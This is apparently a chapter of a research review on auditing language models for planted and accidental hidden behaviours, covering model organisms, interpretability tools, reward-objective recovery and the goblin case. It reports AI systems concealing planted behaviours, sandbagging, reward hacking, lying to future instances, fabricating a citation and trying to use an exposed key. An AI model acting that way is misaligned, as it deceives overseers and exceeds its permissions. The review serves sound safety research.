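AuditBench's target models differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in auditing difficulty came from the training method. If one model mentions submarines in 90% of military conversations and another in 30%, a tool may do better on the first just because the behaviour appears more often.

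Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. (A *model organism* is a model with a planted behaviour that researchers use to study a problem.) They built 61 models from two small language models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. Their control was the *quirk expression rate*:

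rate = answers that show the behaviour / answers to prompts that should trigger it

The researchers adjusted the amount of training data and the size of the training steps until models trained to have the same behaviour showed it at similar rates. Nearly all ended up within 6 percentage points of the reference model for their behaviour. On prompts that shouldn't trigger the behaviour, it appeared 0.14% of the time on average.

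The seven training methods used conversations, documents or pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Six added the behaviour to a finished model, with or without unrelated data. The seventh mixed examples of it into the preference pairs that the developers originally used to train the model, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise.

Even when models expressed their behaviours at similar rates, the tools revealed those behaviours much more easily in some models than in others. No method was consistently the easiest to read, but the seventh usually scored lowest or second-lowest with activation oracles and with steering. Retraining with the data in a different order changed little, so chance is probably not the main explanation, although the researchers checked this only for the cake models.

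They then trained 96 *students*, fresh models that learned a behaviour from conversations written by the planted models or by models instructed to show the behaviour. Each student had a different architecture from its teacher. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the planted models and 16.3% of the time in their students. The rate may be lower in the students because the planted models had learned from unnatural text that left a trace, while the students learned from their teachers' more ordinary answers.

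This kind of copying can also make a behaviour easier to find. Prasanna and colleagues trained student models on ordinary chat answers from 14 AuditBench targets, which served as the teachers. Each student started from the same Llama model as its teacher. When the prompt pressed for a confession, the students confessed in 65% of answers on average at their best point in training, compared with 22% for the teachers. The students seem to have learned the hidden behaviour better than they learned to conceal it. Most of the increase in confessions disappeared when the student started from a different model than its teacher.

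The earlier finding that mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the traces of narrow fine-tuning also held only sometimes. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The tools generally did best when the researchers compared the model with the planted objective to its original version, which an auditor of a new model may not have. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

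### Was the behaviour hidden or the model damaged?

A behaviour could be hard to find because it is well hidden, or because the training damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models from the Lottery study using the *logit lens*, which converts an activation into the words it most resembles. The logit lens revealed more about the behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). This doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that damage is part of the reason some training methods produce behaviours that are harder to find.

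*Pando* (2026) plants simple decision rules in models and tests whether interpretability tools help an agent predict the models' decisions. It argues that methods which struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to work in a real audit. But Wang, Bau and Wallace found that *Pando*'s released models had lost some of their ability to chat and reasoned noticeably differently from the original model. When they retrained 80 of the models more gently, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that had recovered the most ability. The setting may therefore be less favourable than it looks, which would make failures there weaker evidence against the methods.

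They also planted shortcuts in medical models, which learned to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 of these models and found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. When the agent could only chat with a model, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Tools for examining the models' internals helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering the models towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias.

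However, the agent started with ten of the model's answers that showed the bias. In an open search, someone would first have to pick those answers out of thousands and suspect that they had something in common.

### Is anything there at all?

Investigators in these tests usually know that the target has a hidden behaviour. AuditBench's agent must make ten predictions at the end of every run, so it never has to decide whether a model has a hidden behaviour at all. A run can succeed even if nine of the ten predictions are wrong.

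Prasanna and colleagues gave their investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 50 of a model's answers to questions about itself, and allowed it to conclude that nothing was hidden. When an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted was instructed not to deny having a goal, Claude correctly concluded in only 8% of trials that the model had no hidden behaviour. With two other sets of instructions for the Llama model, the figures were 49% and 53%.

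By the same calculation as for the activation oracle, a report of a hidden behaviour in the first case multiplies the odds that the model has one by at most 100/92, so it is almost no evidence. With the other instructions, a report at most about doubles those odds.

The content of the investigator's reports can still be informative. Most of the false reports described a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which could apply to almost any chatbot. For 12 of the 14 AuditBench behaviours, a control student whose teacher had no planted behaviour confessed to that behaviour in at most 1.5% of its answers. Repeated confessions to favouring Russia would therefore be much better evidence than a general admission of having a secret goal.

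People can also find it hard to clear innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming. In the first phase, they classified one model correctly and flagged all three innocent models. In the second phase, they classified two correctly.

AuditBench's scoring could count a real discovery as a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove quirks that Llama already had, so an agent might find a problem that nobody planted. The grader accepts only the planted behaviour, so an agent that reported the other problem instead would get the same score as one that found nothing.

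## Have they found behaviours or goals that training produced by accident?

Behaviours that surprised the developers are a fairer test than planted ones. In one of the best-documented cases, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models used more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked to include both words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%.

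This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit grew with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without it.

The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same training task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher, so mentioning creatures had apparently become a shortcut to looking nerdy.

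That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to later training that reused the model's own answers as examples. It found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, which fits this explanation. Training the same model with and without the faulty reward would be a more direct test, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

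The investigation relied on word counts, reward scores and a search of the training data. OpenAI describes no analysis of activations. People noticed the symptom, and "goblin" was on the list of words to count because one of them had been struck by it. A program that compared every word's frequency before and after the launch could have listed "goblin" without anyone suggesting it. But many rare words probably become more or less common between versions, so someone might still have had to pick this one out as odd.

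*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more unintended behaviours in September, some more serious than this. Models told future instances of themselves to lie, made up a citation and tried to use an exposed key to a service. OpenAI now wants to publish such reports quickly, even if it hasn't fully explained the behaviour.

### Odd answers in ordinary chats

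Tools that read activations might help find the cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues tested this on behaviours nobody had planted.

The researchers took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had a model answer each one 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers, rated how unexpected the behaviour was from 1 to 5, and kept behaviours that scored at least 3 and occurred in at least 30% of the answers. Claude had no list of behaviours to look for, but the researchers had to show it what they found interesting. With only written criteria, it tended to pick uninteresting cases that were too similar, so they also gave it examples from a pool of 185.

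An agent then investigated each behaviour by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, and sampling 30 new answers after each edit. Another model counted how often the behaviour occurred, using the same yes/no question throughout. An edit counted as mattering if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers discarded edits in between. This gave them correct answers to test the tools against, even though nobody knew the causes beforehand. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in Claude fees.

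Some of the causes were clearly shortcuts. In one case, Qwen3 8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers when that show came first in the list, but in only 4 when the show came last. In the model's written reasoning, the stated reason for the choice was that the show was a big hit.

As mentioned earlier, interpretability tools didn't help a second agent predict which edits would matter. The agent could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma 3 27B, with three different models as the agent:

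| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more calls, or more tokens per call, made no real difference.

The agents did pay attention to the tools. With the NLA, Claude was more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't matter, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

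In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name was the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant.

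### Why accidents are harder than planted behaviours

The same kinds of tools have helped find some planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves foreign content in a model's activations. For example, if a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active even though the conversation never mentions it.

The cause of an accidental behaviour is more often an ordinary part of the prompt. In the coding error described earlier, Gemma misstated a function's range because the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". Any good tool should show that Gemma represents those names, but it should also show that Gemma represents everything else in the prompt, so the analyst still needs to know which part caused the error.

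In the NLA's descriptions, a language model found at least one clue supporting the proposed cause for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. Finding a clue should therefore multiply the odds that an edit matters by about 1.6. Adding the clues to the agent's predictions raised the AUROC by just 0.001, so most of this information was already visible in the conversation.

This is good evidence that current tools add little when someone can read the conversation. But in the cases tested, anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. Tools are most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. The agents were also allowed only to read activations, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment. Methods that trace connections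 through a model's weights might do better.

The study also applied the tools to behaviours that Claude had already found by reading answers, so it provides little evidence about whether an SAE or an NLA could have drawn attention to those behaviours initially.

### Could someone have guessed the cause?

Supporters of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had done this, including the Russian replies to English prompts. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. They repeated this ten times for each case and model.

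In every case, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies, the faulty training data was Claude Opus 4.1's first guess in nine of ten attempts and Opus 4.5's in three of ten.

This makes the Russian case less impressive as a discovery. Guessing may have been easier because the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and someone would still have to check several guesses. But finding the faulty examples in the training data settled the case, and a good guess could have led to them too. The researchers make a similar point about a model's unspoken reasoning about its grader, which auditors usually suspect before they begin.

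Some methods search a model's answers automatically. In one comparison, Pope and colleagues' program proposed that an altered model left more blanks for the user to fill in, restated questions without answering them and got more dates wrong. These are useful descriptions of symptoms nobody had listed, but they don't explain the causes.

Other searches look for prompts that bring out a particular behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a search by Chowdhury and colleagues, who found prompts that make the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it has not. About a million attempts to make the same model lash out at a user in anger failed.

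*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* checked this difference by training the model on examples of each behaviour while adjusting only a few weights. A behaviour that is already easy to bring out should need fewer adjusted weights. With 5% of the adjustable weights, the false claims about code scored 0.64 on a measure of how far training had brought out the behaviour, while the angry outbursts scored 0. Training presumably produced the false claims by accident, but the check required someone to name the behaviour and supply 500 examples of it.

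### Working out what the reward encouraged

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward that had an effect nobody intended. Obj-Disco, a method from Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, tries to describe such effects in plain language. It needs the reward scores from a training run and several *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. It approximates the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

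*r*(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σₙ *w*ₙ*r*ₙ(*x*, *y*)

Each *r*ₙ is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives the response for one objective, such as "increase response length", and *w*ₙ is the objective's weight. The program adds objectives one at a time:

1. It finds prompts for which the current sum predicts the reward badly.
2. It shows a language model how successive checkpoints answered those prompts and asks what is changing.
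3. It picks the suggested objective that most reduces the error.
4. It keeps this objective only if other language models score it similarly and the scores follow a steady trend across checkpoints.

Suppose a response has a reward of 0.8, and the only objective so far is "add detail", with a weight of 0.5. If the response scores 1 for detail, that objective accounts for 0.5 of the reward and leaves 0.3 unexplained. If many responses with large unexplained rewards give advice on committing crimes, the language model may suggest giving such advice as the next objective.

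The researchers tried Obj-Disco on Qwen3 4B, which they trained with a publicly available reward model for helpfulness. In one trial, the objectives it listed included clearer, more specific advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Over 34 trials, it listed at least one harmful objective 58.8% of the time. Asking a language model for a list of objectives never produced a harmful one. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives produced at least one 44.1% of the time, which was not reliably worse than Obj-Disco.

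Nobody had planted the permissiveness or suggested it to the program. But the researchers chose this setting because it was prone to unintended changes, so a harmful objective was not very surprising. The results also varied between trials. According to one list, training was *reducing* the endorsement of illegal activities, with a small weight of 0.03, while increasing prejudiced language.

Even with a perfect description of the reward, we wouldn't know which goal the model had learned. The video-game agent described earlier was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run right. Chen and colleagues trained new models on the objectives that Obj-Disco had listed, and the new models earned over 90% of the original models' reward. However, two models can earn the same reward in different ways. When participants chose which of four responses was most like the original model's, they picked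 the new model's response 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward without access to the original scores. They assume that training changes the probability of a response from π to π′ according to its reward *R*:

π′(*y*|*x*) ∝ π(*y*|*x*) exp(*R*(*x*, *y*) / β)

The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If β is 1, a response that became four times as likely should have a reward about 1.39 (ln 4) higher than a response to the same prompt whose probability didn't change.

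To estimate *R*, the researchers train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also includes four responses from the original model. An SAE then splits the network's score into contributions from separate features. In tests with five known reward models, the recovered rewards ranked responses much as the real ones did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

This could in principle reveal an unexpected reward, but someone has to decide which features are legitimate. IR³ relies on roughly 100 to 500 examples of reward hacking that people have already labelled, and flags any feature whose average contribution to those examples is more than two standard deviations above normal. It flagged 22 features for a model that wrote overly long answers, including some for restating points and adding needless caveats, and 19 for a model that refused too many harmless requests.

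These features show in some detail how each problem works, but the researchers knew about both problems beforehand. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing labelled examples limits the method's use for unanticipated reward hacking.

### Repeated entries in a diary

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a surprising result from training a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained on the map and 0.02 for each message it sent during the movement phases.

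The researchers ran logs of the model's games through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and used an SAE with 262,000 features to describe the text. They didn't examine the activations of the model they were training. They then looked for features that became more or less active as training went on. A language model labelled the most promising ones, discarded those it rated uninteresting and grouped the rest by theme. Among other things, the groups showed that the model being trained increasingly spoke like Napoleon, with royal titles, and switched languages in the middle of conversations.

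One feature responded to duplicate messages, which were predictable because every message earned a small reward. But when the researchers investigated by hand, they were surprised to find that the model had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second feature tracked these entries, and simple text matching confirmed that both kinds of repetition had increased.

The SAE led the researchers to the relevant part of the logs, but they noticed the diary by reading. They think the reward for messages taught the model a habit that spread to a similar action, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Repeating the training without that reward would test this. The diary is also mild evidence against this model having a general goal of earning reward, since a model with that goal would have had no obvious reason to repeat its diary entries.

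The features also distinguished this training run from another that stopped improving. The two runs earned similar rewards until about the ninth step, but a classifier could tell their logs apart from the sixth step, mainly because the better run had learned to end a phase of the game correctly. This might be useful as an early warning, but there were only two runs and the classifier had labels for both, so we don't know whether someone watching a single new run would have recognised the problem in time.

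### Clear descriptions that misled people

Yan and colleagues also tested whether their findings were useful to people. Three experts who had worked on the training environment gave the grouped features average ratings of 0.85 out of 1 for helpfulness and 0.83 for clarity.

The results were much more mixed when people had to use the descriptions. In a second study, 32 volunteers read pairs of short passages from the games and said which came from later in training. Without a hint, they were right about 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They then judged the same pairs with a hint about how the model's behaviour had changed. Some hints came from the SAE features and others from a language model that had read summaries of the logs:

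| What the hint described | Source | Correct with the hint | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into spheres of control | SAE | 100% | +52 |
| Imperial role-play | SAE | 83% | +35 |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | 33% | −15 |
| Use of foreign languages | SAE | 20% | −28 |
| More focus on opposing Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Less trouble with the game's tools | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

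Seven of the twelve hints from SAE features helped, and five made people less accurate, though one of those five had almost no effect. Only one of the six hints from summaries helped. The study collected 277 responses for 18 hints, so the figures for any single hint are rough.

The hint about foreign languages may have been true. When language models did a similar task, a hint about switching languages improved their accuracy by 34 points. But the volunteers were looking for foreign languages, and several of the pairs they read contained none.
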